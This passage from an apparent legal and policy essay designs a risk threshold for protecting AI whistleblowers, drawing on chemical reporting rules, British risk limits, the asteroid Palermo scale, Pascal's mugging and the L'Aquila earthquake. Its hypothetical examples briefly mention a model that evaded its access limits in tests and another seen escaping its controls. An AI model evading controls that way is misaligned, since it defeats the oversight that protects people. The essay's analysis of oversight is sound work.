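The probability of harm depends on both the chance that the chemical can cause the effect at all and the chance that enough people come into contact with it. For grave effects, the guidance relaxes the requirement on contact but keeps a fairly firm requirement for showing that the chemical can cause the effect.

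The same division suits some warnings about AI well. Suppose tests show that a model already in use reliably helps users make a pathogen. The employee who ran the tests does not know how many customers would ask for such help, or how many of them could carry out an attack. A rule modeled on section 8(e) would still protect the warning, because the capability is well established and the possible effect is mass death.

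It suits the extinction warning less well. Nobody can reliably attribute human extinction to a model the way a toxicologist can attribute tumors to a solvent. The guidance partly addresses this problem, because it recognizes that milder effects can be early signs of grave ones and makes them reportable when a second piece of evidence points the same way. Its example is workers who feel dizzy, together with early laboratory results showing that the chemical disturbs the nervous system. An employee could similarly combine the fact that the hypothetical model R-4 got around its access limits in tests with the fact that the company is about to put it in charge of data centers without a reliable way to shut it down.

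The chemical rule also fits poorly when an AI model is only planned. It covers substances made for research and development, so a company can have a duty to report before it sells anything, but the substance has to exist. An AI law would need to cover plans as well.

#### Who must report, and who gets protection

The duty to report applies to companies and to any officer or employee "capable of appreciating the significance" of the information. A company can take over the individuals' duty by setting up an internal procedure and telling its staff about it. Under that procedure, the company must tell the employee in writing whether it passed the report to the EPA. If it did not, it must also tell the employee about the right to go to the agency directly. Section 23 of the act protects employees who do so.

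American chemical law already combines a severity-weighted trigger with a ban on retaliation, and it covers more people than the danger clauses in California and Illinois. Under a similar AI rule, even an engineer who works on payments could qualify for protection if they understood what alarming test results meant.

The written reply would be useful in an AI law too. Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, an employee may have to wait for the company's response, and a deadline for the reply would limit that wait. The EPA's deadline for most chemical reports is 30 days. Companies must report emergencies, such as a spill that seriously threatens people's lives, by telephone as soon as somebody knows about them. A risk does not have to be urgent to be reportable, but urgency affects how fast the company must report it.

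#### Where the standard proved hard to apply

The weighting did cause trouble. In 1991 companies asked what the rules on contamination meant, and the EPA suspended those parts of the guidance until it could clarify them. It proposed new wording in 1993 and received comments from 49 companies and trade associations, many of which wanted "bright lines". The EPA did not finish the final version until 2003.

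Those twelve years are evidence that a sliding scale can be hard to use, but companies had more difficulty with the standard when exposure mattered than when severity nearly settled the question. The agency suspended the parts about contamination, which required companies to judge how widespread a chemical was and whether anyone would be exposed. It left the list of grave health effects in force.

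The agency eventually set some of the thresholds that companies had asked for. Contamination at or below certain official safety limits, such as those for drinking water, does not have to be reported. An AI law could likewise use numerical thresholds to settle the clear cases and leave the rest to judgment.

### A British limit for accidents that kill many people

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This is a single threshold, and it doesn't directly set a limit for an accident that kills 1,000.

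HSE's later guidance for inspectors of major chemical sites, which it has since withdrawn, extended the point into a line. It assumed that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion as the number of deaths rises, so that

*frequency per year × deaths = 1/5,000 × 50 = 0.01*

For 1,000 deaths, the limit is then 1 in 100,000 a year. The next table compares this line with the three test warnings that have a time period, with each probability spread evenly over its period.

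| Test warning | Deaths | Yearly probability | Limit on the line | Times over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned model | 10,000 | 1 in 60 | 1 in 1 million | About 17,000 |
| Disputed evidence (employee) | 1,000 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 100,000 | 400 |
| Disputed evidence (employer) | 1,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 2 |
| Ordinary | 20 | 60% | 1 in 2,000 | 1,200 |

The employer in the disputed-evidence case puts the risk at 0.01% over five years, which is 1 in 50,000 a year, twice the limit. If the model were a chemical plant, the company's own estimate would put it in the intolerable region. Nobody would then have to decide whether 2% or 0.01% is right in order to protect the warning, because both are above the limit.

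The extinction warning doesn't specify a time period, but it is far above the limit for any plausible one. Even if the 1 in 1,000 chance were spread over a thousand years, the risk would be about 800,000 times the limit. The tiny-probability warning would be just below the limit even if its entire probability were concentrated in a single year.

#### How much weight the line can bear

HSE chose the original figure for industrial sites, not as a test for whistleblowers, so extending it to AI is an assumption. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails or a tank leaks from records of many valves and tanks, but no comparable records exist for misaligned AI. HSE also told its inspectors that calculated values only indicated the level of risk, and that its policy was not to enforce reductions based on these mass-casualty calculations alone. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise common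 practice even for industrial uses in the title of their paper, *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

The result also depends on the slope of the line. Some regulators think one accident that kills 1,000 people is worse than a thousand that kill one each, and the Netherlands has used a steeper line for that reason. If the tolerable frequency fell with the square of the number of deaths, the British limit for 1,000 deaths would be 1 in 2 million, and the employer's estimate would be 40 times the limit. If it fell only with the square root, the limit would be about 1 in 22,000, and the employer's estimate would be tolerable. The employee's estimate of 1 in 250 exceeds the limit on all three lines.

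HSE's guidance once gave large accidents extra weight to account for greater aversion to them. HSE later preferred to use the expected number of deaths alone, because researchers had questioned the mathematics behind the extra weight. That supports multiplying probability by the number of deaths as a starting point, but it does not show that society should treat extinction as merely 8 billion separate deaths.

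The guidance also sets a lower line, below which it treats risks as "broadly acceptable." This line is about 100 times below the intolerable level, or 1 in 10 million a year for 1,000 deaths. Between the two lines, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and it must explain what more it could do and why it hasn't done it. An employee may know both, so there is a good case for protecting warnings in this range too. The upper line is the more cautious choice for a new law because it excludes more warnings and is still low enough to include the employer's figure.

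### How astronomers rank asteroids

Astronomers often find an asteroid that has a small chance of hitting the Earth decades from now. They cannot track every one equally closely, so they need a way to decide which deserve more attention. Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, proposed the Palermo scale for this purpose. It compares the asteroid's chance of impact with the *background risk*, which is the chance that some other object at least as energetic will hit the Earth first:

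*PS = log₁₀ [P ÷ (f × T)]*, with *f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8)*

Here *P* is the probability of the impact, *T* is the number of years until it would happen, *E* is its energy in megatons of TNT, and *f* is the yearly frequency of impacts with at least that much energy. Bigger impacts are rarer, so *f* falls as *E* rises, and a large asteroid can reach the same score as a small one at a lower probability.

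A score of 0 means the asteroid is as threatening as the background risk. Each point up or down changes the threat by a factor of ten, so −2 means 1% of the background risk. According to *The Palermo Technical Impact Hazard Scale*, scores between −2 and 0 merit careful monitoring, and positive scores generally merit some concern.

Two of the examples in Chesley and colleagues show what the weighting does:

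| Asteroid and year of possible impact | Probability | Energy (megatons) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 SG344, in 2030 | 1 in 500 | 1.1 | −2.59 |
| 1997 XF11, in 2040 | 1 in 50,000 | 240,000 | −0.45 |

The second impact was a hundred times less likely, but relative to the background risk it was about 140 times more threatening. A likelihood requirement would have picked out the wrong asteroid. A high score also triggered only a modest response. Astronomers looked for more observations, found 1997 XF11 in old images, and ruled the impact out. The original calculation was not a false alarm that anyone should have been punished for.

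For specialists, the Palermo scale replaced the older and cruder Torino scale, which was made for the public. The Torino scale gives whole numbers from 0 to 10 and scores every impact below one megaton as 0. Chesley and colleagues objected that two almost identical asteroids could score on opposite sides of a boundary and look very different. California's threshold of more than 50 casualties can likewise make two almost identical risks look very different.

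An AI law could not copy the formula, however. The background frequency comes largely from counting craters on the Moon, and there is no such record for AI disasters. For a harm that has never happened, the formula would divide by an observed frequency of zero. A law could substitute the frequency of a similar harm from another cause, such as natural pandemics for an AI-assisted one, but loss of control over an AI system has no obvious substitute. Multiplying probability by deaths, as on the British line, at least does not require a historical frequency.

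### A draft clause

The following clause for an AI whistleblower law takes its structure from the chemical rule and its numbers from the extended British line.

> 1. An employer may not punish a worker for giving an authorized recipient information that the worker reasonably believes shows a substantial risk to human life or health from an AI system or a plan to build or use one.
> 2. Whether a risk is substantial depends on the probability and severity of the harm together. The more severe the harm, the lower the probability needed.
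> 3. The worker must have specific evidence of a serious danger and a reasoned explanation of how it could lead to harm of the severity claimed. The evidence need not be conclusive, and the harm need not be imminent or have a precedent.
> 4. A court shall presume that a risk is substantial if a reasonable person with the worker's knowledge could place it at or above a level in the schedule. The worker need not state a number.
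> 5. In deciding whether a risk is substantial, a court shall not consider the benefits of the system or the cost of restricting it.

| Possible deaths | Probability in any one year |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 or more | 1 in 1 million |

Paragraph 4 gives employees some certainty before they speak, and paragraph 2 covers risks that the schedule omits, such as a danger to three people. The schedule stops at 1 in a million, so it does not protect a warning about a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction.

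Four of the five test warnings would meet the schedule's probability thresholds on the employee's own estimate, provided that the extinction risk isn't spread over more than a thousand years. They would still have to satisfy paragraph 3. An employee who says only that the company is moving too fast and could kill everyone would fail that requirement, whatever probability they gave. Paragraph 3 is the clause's main protection against a flood of warnings, because the schedule's thresholds are low enough for almost anyone worried about AI to claim they are met.

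A legislature that found the schedule too generous could multiply every probability in it by 100. A danger to 1,000 people would then need a yearly probability of at least 1 in 1,000. The employer's estimate in the disputed case would be too low, but the employee's estimate of 1 in 250 would still be enough, as would the estimates in the planned-model and ordinary warnings.

### Whether anyone can estimate the inputs

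One objection to the clause is that employees and courts cannot know the probability or the number of deaths. Critics of California's law already complain that employees cannot calculate whether a danger would hurt more than 50 people, and this clause adds the probability as a second unknown. Hand himself wrote in *Moisan v. Loftus*, two years after the barge case, that the probability could be estimated in theory if there were statistics, but that there never are. In a report on nuclear power, HSE acknowledged that many experts thought quantifying risk was "too uncertain" and too hard for most people to grasp. It published its figures anyway because it believed the public should have an accurate account of major industrial risks.

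Rough estimates may be good enough, however, because the clause only requires a worker to know whether a risk is above or below a limit. In the comparison with the British limit, the employees' estimates exceed it by factors of 400 to 17,000, so each could be 100 times too high and the warning would still qualify. Only the employer's estimate, at twice the limit, is close. Astronomers work with similar imprecision. Chesley and colleagues say that a calculated impact probability can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. A tenfold error moves an asteroid by about one point on a scale where the scores in their examples run from about −11 to 0.

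Courts can also compare risks by powers of ten without setting an exact limit. In a 1980 case about benzene, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the workplace safety agency must find a "significant risk" before it sets a standard. The lead opinion said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from regularly inhaling gasoline vapors significant. It left the agency to judge the risks in between. These were risks to each exposed person, so a 1 in 1,000 risk would mean about a thousand deaths among a million people. The extinction warning, at the same probability, concerns a single event that most likely would not happen but would kill everyone if it did.

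If officials with several warnings to check sorted them by the order of magnitude of expected deaths, the extinction warning would come first and the warning about the planned model second. The disputed-evidence warning and the ordinary one would tie, but the difference between them is too small to justify investigating one rather than the other.

Errors can compound, though. An estimate that is ten times too high on both probability and deaths is 100 times too high on expected deaths. The two groups of forecasters who spent eight weeks discussing AI risk ended up more than 100 times apart. Where reasonable estimates fall on both sides of the schedule, paragraph 4 favors the worker, because it requires only that a reasonable person could place the risk above the line.

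Weighting by severity gives employees a reason to exaggerate how large a disaster would be, whereas a likelihood requirement gives them a reason to exaggerate how probable it is. Claiming 8 billion deaths is as easy as claiming 80, so the employee would have to explain how the danger could reach the size claimed. A court that was unconvinced by the step from 80 deaths to 8 billion could still protect the warning as one about 80 deaths.

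## Very small probabilities and the cost of false alarms

If a larger harm can make up for a lower probability, then a large enough harm can make up for any probability at all. The tiny-probability test warning concerns a one-in-a-trillion chance that everyone dies. Counting only people now alive, that is 0.008 expected deaths, the lowest figure of the five. But extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who would otherwise have been born later. If a billion people were alive at any time over the next billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10^16 of them. Adding their lives to the loss gives

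*10^16 × 10^-12 = 10,000*

expected lives lost. That is 20 times the figure for the planned-model warning, so an official who ranked warnings this way would investigate a one-in-a-trillion risk before a 5% chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people.

Philosophers disagree about whether a life that never begins is a loss, but the problem remains even if we leave such lives out. Any trigger that multiplies probability by harm gives the same kind of result if the claimed harm is large enough.

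### Pascal's mugging

In the 17th century, Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth believing in God. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a version with finite stakes. A stranger threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless the victim hands over five dollars. The arrows are a notation for extremely large numbers. Even 3^^^3, which has one arrow fewer, is a tower of more than 7 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below.

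The stranger is almost certainly lying. But under common formal versions of Occam's razor, a claim is less probable the longer its shortest description is, and a short description can specify an enormous number. The size of the threat can therefore grow much faster than its probability shrinks, and the expected harm of refusing can far outweigh the loss of five dollars.

Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turns the problem into a dialogue. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that a mugger has magic powers. The money in his wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return (extract in *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*). Pascal hands over the wallet because the expected return is 100 happy days, compared with the one he gives up.

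In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger tries to get a free pint of beer by appealing to plausible facts about humanity's long-term future, and to the minuscule chance that an everyday action affects it, rather than to magic. An employee could use the same argument to claim protection for almost any complaint, since even a late software update might have a one-in-a-trillion chance of contributing to extinction.

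A practical weakness of the argument is that one-in-a-trillion chances, if they count at all, also count against investigating the complaint. The investigation might distract officials from a real danger, or delay a repair that would have prevented a disaster. Nobody can estimate such effects well enough to tell whether investigating would make extinction slightly more or less likely.

### Fanaticism and the alternatives

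It is hard to reject the mugger's reasoning without accepting something else that seems wrong. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. This looks like an excellent trade. He then keeps offering new trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and the person dies that night.

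Each trade looked good, but together they were a disaster. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory for comparing such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- **Recklessness.** The theory recommends giving up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something good enough.
- **Timidity.** At some point, the theory permits refusing a trade that slightly lowers the probability of a benefit, however much larger the benefit becomes.
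- **Non-transitivity.** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The same problem arises for harms. Suppose one danger is certain to kill ten people, a second has a 99.9% chance of killing 100, and each later danger is ten times as large and very slightly less probable. Each seems worse than the one before. If the series continued long enough, the danger ranked worst would be one that almost certainly never happens. A trigger that weights severity without limit is reckless in this sense, and one that stops giving extra weight to larger harms is timid.

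*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defends a view very close to recklessness. *Fanaticism* is the view that, for any modest benefit and any probability above zero, some benefit is large enough that having that probability of getting it is better than getting the modest benefit for certain. Suppose a donor can spend $2,000 either on bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria or on speculative physics research that has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. A fanatic would fund the research even if that chance were 1 in 10^100.

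Wilkinson finds this counterintuitive, but he argues that the alternatives are worse. If we reject fanaticism, for example, the better of two options can depend on remote events that neither option affects, such as events in ancient Egypt. Beckstead and Thomas raise a similar objection to timidity. If the total value of good lives has an upper limit, helping millions of people out of poverty could matter less because many good things happened long ago in distant galaxies.

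Wilkinson also distrusts our intuitions about small probabilities, and he cites studies relevant to courts. Jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in 1,000,000. Many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. A judge who feels that a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster is practically nothing may be making the same mistake. But even if it is a mistake to round 1% down to zero, it doesn't follow that a one-in-a-trillion chance deserves attention.

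Monton (2019) argues the opposite in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. People who always maximize expected utility will sometimes make choices that, with high probability, leave them "poor and on death's door" for no benefit. Monton concludes that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Philosophers call this *Nicolausian discounting*, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in a letter of 1714.

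A legislature does not have to settle this debate. Wilkinson, Beckstead and Thomas ask which prospects are better, while a whistleblower law determines when an employer may punish someone for speaking. The law can refuse to protect one-in-a-trillion warnings because courts and officials should spend their time on other matters, just as a court can refuse to hear a lawsuit over one cent without ruling that a cent is worthless.

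### Where to put a probability floor

The simplest way to exclude the mugger is a *probability floor*, a minimum probability below which a risk does not count, however large the harm. One objection is that any number chosen is arbitrary. With a floor of 1 in a million a year, a risk of 1 in 999,999 counts but one of 1 in 1,000,001 does not, although nobody could tell the two apart.

*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) lists further problems with ignoring improbable possibilities. People who do so become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a small risk of a bad outcome and an equal risk of a far worse one. Which possibilities they ignore also depends on how they describe the world.

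That last problem would let both sides of a lawsuit manipulate the result. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe, which is ten times the floor. The employer could list 20 equally likely ways for it to happen, each at 1 in 2 million, and argue that each is too improbable to count. It could also quote the risk per week, which is about 1 in 5 million. An employee could raise a yearly risk of 1 in a billion to the floor by adding it up over a thousand years or a thousand similar models.

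Beckstead and Thomas point out that a simple floor can exclude even a 50% chance, because almost any outcome can be divided into slightly different versions that are each very improbable. They describe a better rule, *tail discounting*, which uses the probability of an outcome at least as extreme as the given one. They still think it is too timid to be a good theory of value, but it suggests how to write a floor into law. A court should look at the total probability of all harms at least as severe as the one in the warning, from one AI system or plan in one year. An employer then can't get below the floor by treating each route to disaster separately, and the one-year limit keeps an employee from reaching it by adding up the risk over centuries.

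Even then, if 1,000 companies each ran a model with a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million, the total risk would be about 1 in 10,000, but no employee's warning would meet a floor of 1 in a million. Setting the floor much lower is the best protection against this.

The probability floor would be less arbitrary if it were set near the level of risk that nature already imposes. The formula behind the Palermo asteroid scale gives a frequency of about 1 in 80 million a year for impacts of at least 100 million megatons, roughly the energy of the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs. A floor of 1 in 100 million a year would be close to that. This gives a legislature a reason to choose that number, though it doesn't show that smaller risks are unimportant.

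The severity-weighted draft clause needs such a floor, because its second paragraph covers risks outside the schedule and sets no minimum probability. An employee could use that paragraph, together with 10^16 future lives, to claim protection for the tiny-probability warning. One more sentence would prevent this:

> A risk is not substantial if no reasonable person with the worker's knowledge could put the total probability of harm that severe above 1 in 100 million in any one year.

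With this floor, the law would not have to take a position on future lives. The extended British line sets its limit at 0.01 expected deaths a year. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the lowest probability that can reach the limit is

*0.01 ÷ 8 billion = 1.25 × 10^-12*

or about 1 in 800 billion. Counting future lives would therefore help only warnings about risks even smaller than that, which the floor excludes anyway. The extinction warning, at 1 in 1,000, does not need them.

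The tiny-probability warning fails by a factor of at least 10,000. This seems right, because it is hard to imagine evidence for an estimate of one in a trillion rather than one in a billion or one in a quadrillion. An employee who had seen a model evade its limits would have reason to estimate a much higher probability. An employer would find one in a trillion just as hard to justify, because its analysis could contain a mistake.

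### Listening costs less than stopping

Excluding one-in-a-trillion risks still leaves a wide range of probabilities, from 1 in 100 million up to several percent. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) argues that when catastrophe is possible, precautions against the worst case make sense, for three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses. Politicians may delay precautions without good reason when they cost money now and the benefits are in the distant future. And the probabilities may be unknown, which makes the problem one of uncertainty rather than risk.

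All three apply to warnings about AI, and the second is a good reason to let employees speak before officials feel any pressure to act. But a principle that covers every *possible* catastrophe could also cover the one the mugger threatens, and precautions can be dangerous too. A rule against any action with a 1% chance of serious harm would forbid many actions, and sometimes inaction as well. The probability we should require before taking a precaution therefore depends on what we would lose by taking it.

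Suppose that handling a warning costs *c*, that heeding it removes a share *q* of the risk, and that the disaster would cause a loss *L*. If the probability of disaster is *p*, handling the warning prevents an expected loss of *p × q × L*. This is worth the cost when *p × q × L* is greater than *c*, so the break-even probability is

*p\* = c ÷ (q × L)*

This is the Hand formula rearranged, with *q* added because a precaution rarely removes the whole risk. If handling a warning costs $1 million and removes a tenth of the risk of a $10 billion loss, then

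*p\* = $1 million ÷ (0.1 × $10 billion) = 0.1%*

Now suppose officials halt a $1 billion project and so remove the whole risk. The break-even probability is $1 billion ÷ $10 billion, or 10%. That is 100 times the break-even probability for listening to the warning, even though halting the project removes ten times as much of the risk.

The next table applies the same costs to the test warnings, valuing each death at $10 million and counting only people now alive.

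| Test warning | Probability | Worth handling above | Worth halting the project above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned model | 5% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Disputed evidence | 2% (employee); 0.01% (employer) | 0.1% | 10% |
| Extinction | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 8 billion | 1 in 80 million |
| Tiny probability | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 8 billion | 1 in 80 million |
| Ordinary | 60% | 5% | Never |

The disputed-evidence warning shows the difference most clearly, because on the employee's estimate officials should investigate it but not stop the project. The ordinary warning is also worth investigating, although halting a $1 billion project would cost more than the harm. The tiny-probability warning justifies neither an investigation nor a halt. If the 10^16 future lives counted, however, it would justify both, and the formula would favor halting a $1 billion project because of a one-in-a-trillion risk. Comparing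 costs therefore does not solve the problem of Pascal's mugging, so the law still needs the probability floor.

The dollar figures are only an illustration, and the formula leaves out several costs, most obviously leaked secrets. If each warning has a 1% chance of exposing a secret worth $500 million, the expected cost per warning rises by $5 million, and *p\** rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. Limiting who may receive weak warnings would reduce this cost. The formula also leaves out strategic complaints. If nine out of ten warnings come from employees who only want protection from dismissal, officials spend $10 million for every sincere warning, which by itself raises *p\** from 0.1% to 1%.

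The formula also treats *c* as fixed. If an office can investigate 50 warnings a year and receives 500, each investigation means neglecting another report, which may be more important. But the law need not require anyone to investigate a protected warning. Officials can read it and put it aside, at a cost far below $1 million. The formula also leaves out the possibility that a company takes more care because it knows its employees can speak.

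Lost trust is harder to put into numbers. If a warning only just qualifies at 0.1%, there is a 99.9% chance that no disaster will follow even if everyone ignores it. Most qualifying warnings could therefore look like false alarms in hindsight. If officials grow tired of apparent false alarms and heed only half the warnings they handle, the benefit halves and *p\** doubles.

### The L'Aquila earthquake

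Small earthquakes had been shaking the area around L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, for about three months when a magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 3:32 a.m. on 6 April 2009. It killed 309 people and left tens of thousands homeless.

Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, had been predicting earthquakes since February. He relied on measurements of radon, a radioactive gas that comes out of the ground, which he took with detectors of his own design. According to Italian newspapers quoted in Discover's *Scientist Smackdown*, vans with loudspeakers drove around L'Aquila telling people to leave their houses. Giuliani also told the mayor of another town that an earthquake would strike within 24 hours, and the deadline passed without one, as the Los Angeles Times' *Did scientist foresee the Italy quake?* reported. Somebody reported him to the police for "spreading alarm",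 and he had to remove his findings from the internet. The authorities issued a gagging injunction against him a week before the disaster, according to Dacey (2010), in *Could we have predicted L'Aquila?*

Nobody had validated Giuliani's method. Thomas Jordan, the seismologist who chaired the international commission that Italy set up after the earthquake, writes in *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) that Giuliani raised at least two false alarms, and that there is no hard evidence he gave the public or any authority a valid prediction of the main earthquake. Rain and changes in air pressure also release radon, and the physicist John Rundle said in Scientific American's *Did a Technician Accurately Forecast the L'Aquila Earthquake* that the gas gives "too many false positives to be useful". Someone who keeps predicting earthquakes in a seismic region will eventually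 make a prediction shortly before one.

The authorities made the opposite mistake. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's civil protection department, called a meeting of experts in L'Aquila on 31 March. In a wiretapped phone call beforehand, he said its purpose was "to reassure the public". The experts concluded that a series of small earthquakes was not a sure sign of a large one, which was true but incomplete. Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, who was not a seismologist, had already falsely told reporters that there was "no danger" because the tremors were releasing energy.

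Late on 5 April a strong tremor shook the city. Vincenzo Vittorini and his wife discussed whether to take their nine-year-old daughter and spend the night outside, as people in the region often do after tremors. He remembered the official reassurances and persuaded them to stay inside. Their apartment building collapsed a few hours later, and his wife and daughter died.

Jordan estimates that the tremors had raised the probability of a large earthquake to perhaps 100 times the long-term average. But that probability was still so low that sounding an alarm would have been more than 100 times as likely to be wrong as not sounding one. The authorities could have told people about the increase and advised them on how to prepare. Jordan thinks Giuliani distracted them into answering a yes-or-no question about whether a big earthquake was coming. If so, his unfounded warning kept the public from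 getting a sound one, which is what defenders of strict standards worry about.

The right response depended on the exact probability. van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010), in *When are mitigation actions warranted*, compared the costs and benefits for L'Aquila and found that evacuation is rarely worth its cost. They recommended concentrating on the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil. Gulia, Tormann and colleagues (2016), in *Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b values*, compared several models of the daily probability of an earthquake as large as the one on 6 April:

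| Model | Daily probability just before the earthquake |
|---|---|
| Long-term average | 0.002% |
| Includes the increase in small earthquakes | 0.01% |
| Also includes the shift toward stronger tremors | 0.45% |

The last figure was high enough to justify a short evacuation. By the cost formula, a probability of 0.01% justifies only precautions that cost less than 1/10,000 of the loss they would prevent, while 0.45% justifies precautions that cost up to about 1/220 of that loss. But Gulia and colleagues did their analysis years later, knowing that a large earthquake had followed.

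In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter. Many scientists abroad had protested against the prosecution because they believed it punished the defendants for failing to predict an earthquake. According to *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial*, the court accepted that nobody could have predicted it, but blamed the defendants for leaving residents certain that no strong earthquake was coming.

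An appeals court acquitted the six scientists in November 2014, and Italy's highest court upheld the acquittals a year later, according to INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court*. Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reported that the highest court also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction. According to Eos, the appeal judges had blamed him partly for his reassuring interview, which he recorded before the experts met. Bertolaso was tried separately and acquitted in 2016, according to ANSA's *Bertolaso acquitted in L'Aquila quake trial* (2016).

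Giuliani's case helps in designing a danger standard, even though he was not a whistleblower reporting on his employer. A law that required sound evidence would not have protected his predictions. But refusing to protect a warning is much milder than forbidding someone to give it. The injunction did not show that Giuliani's method was wrong, and after the earthquake it made him look like a man the state had silenced for telling the truth.

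Suppose instead that a seismologist in the civil protection department had privately told officials that the public reassurance was false because the daily risk, though still below 1%, had risen perhaps 100-fold. That warning would have been accurate and easy to check, and it might have persuaded officials to correct the reassurance before 6 April. But it would have failed any test that required the earthquake to be likely.

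## Matching the recipient to the strength of the evidence

Giuliani's radon readings caused trouble in L'Aquila largely because vans with loudspeakers broadcast warnings to people who could not check his method. If he had sent the same readings in confidence to a group of seismologists, they would probably have lost no more than an afternoon checking them.

*Graded protection* applies this idea to whistleblower law. An employee with weak or speculative evidence is protected only when warning a small, confidential audience. As the evidence gets stronger, protection extends to warning more distant recipients, such as regulators, legislators and eventually the press.

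A wider audience calls for stronger evidence because a mistaken warning does more harm when more people hear it. In the cost example that included a 1% chance of exposing a $500 million secret, a warning was worth handling if the probability of disaster was above 0.6%. A secure office that cut the chance of a leak to 0.1% would lower that threshold to 0.15%, while publishing the secret would raise it to about 50%. Publicity might also push the company to act, which would lower the threshold for publishing, and many warnings contain no secret.

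### Good faith and reasonable cause in California and Illinois

California's SB 53 roughly matches the recipient to the strength of the evidence. Large frontier developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. According to the text of the law on FindLaw, employees may use it if they believe "in good faith" that their information indicates a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. That belief only has to be honest. The clause that forbids retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe" in the same danger, so the employee also needs adequate grounds.

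LawAI points out the gap this creates. Suppose an employee sees one ambiguous test log, honestly concludes that a model is escaping its controls, and reports it through the anonymous channel. Only four people had access to the log, so her managers work out who sent the report and fire her. Although she used the channel as the law intended, she has no claim under the retaliation clause if a court decides that one log did not give her reasonable cause.

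She also loses the procedural help that comes with a claim. SB 53 puts the same heavy burden of proof on the company as the Whistleblower Protection Act puts on a federal agency. A judge deciding whether to issue a temporary order against the company must also consider the chilling effect on other employees.

Anonymity is supposed to prevent this, but it works badly for the most useful reports. The facts about the model R-4 make the detailed version of the extinction warning easy to check, but perhaps only a few people at the company know all of them.

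California courts let people sue over a dismissal that violates a fundamental public policy. The fired employee could also argue that punishing someone for using a channel the state requires is such a violation. The argument is plausible, but few people would want to risk their job on it.

The gap is much smaller in Illinois. SB 315 has the same two standards, but the state's general Whistleblower Act requires only good faith from an employee who reports to a government agency, a supervisor, a principal officer or a board member. If an outside firm runs the anonymous channel, the company could argue that the report went to none of these recipients. The employee could respond that SB 315 requires the company to share such reports with its officers and directors every quarter.

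SB 53 sets a lower bar for using the internal channel than for protection from retaliation, which requires the same grounds whether an employee tells a manager or the attorney general. California could fix this by prohibiting companies from punishing anyone who uses the internal channel in good faith. Some employees who expected to lose their jobs would send baseless reports to gain protection, and it would be hard to prove that they did not believe their own reports. But an internal report exposes no secrets to outsiders, so a mistaken one does limited damage.

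### Wider audiences for graver dangers

Britain and Australia both let some warnings of grave danger reach the press.

Under British law, a disclosure needs the right content and also the right recipient. The Employment Tribunal (2023) noted that in the vast majority of its cases the worker had told the employer, which is the easiest route. Linklaters' *Blowing the whistle to the media* explains that the conditions get stricter as the recipient gets further from the employment relationship. A worker who goes to the press must normally:

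- reasonably believe that the information is substantially true;
- not act for personal gain;
- have one of three permitted reasons for going outside, such as having already raised the matter;
- act reasonably in all the circumstances.

Section 43H of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* removes the third condition if the failure is "of an exceptionally serious nature". The worker then does not have to tell the employer first, but a tribunal deciding whether the disclosure was reasonable must consider who received it.

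*Stewart v Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* shows how an employer's behavior can make it reasonable to take a warning to a wider audience. A civil servant gave the BBC an anonymous interview about the British evacuation from Afghanistan and the danger to people in Kabul. A colleague had already raised similar concerns internally and resigned, and ministers were publicly denying what he said. The tribunal found it reasonable for her to go to the BBC because she could expect a similar response if she complained internally.

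Section 43H doesn't mention probability or timing, but it applies only to disclosures that already qualify under section 43B. A warning about a future danger must therefore still concern someone who is "likely to be endangered". Severity affects who may receive the warning but doesn't change the likelihood requirement. If a tribunal reads "likely" as applying to the harm, the extinction warning is unprotected even when the employee tells a manager.

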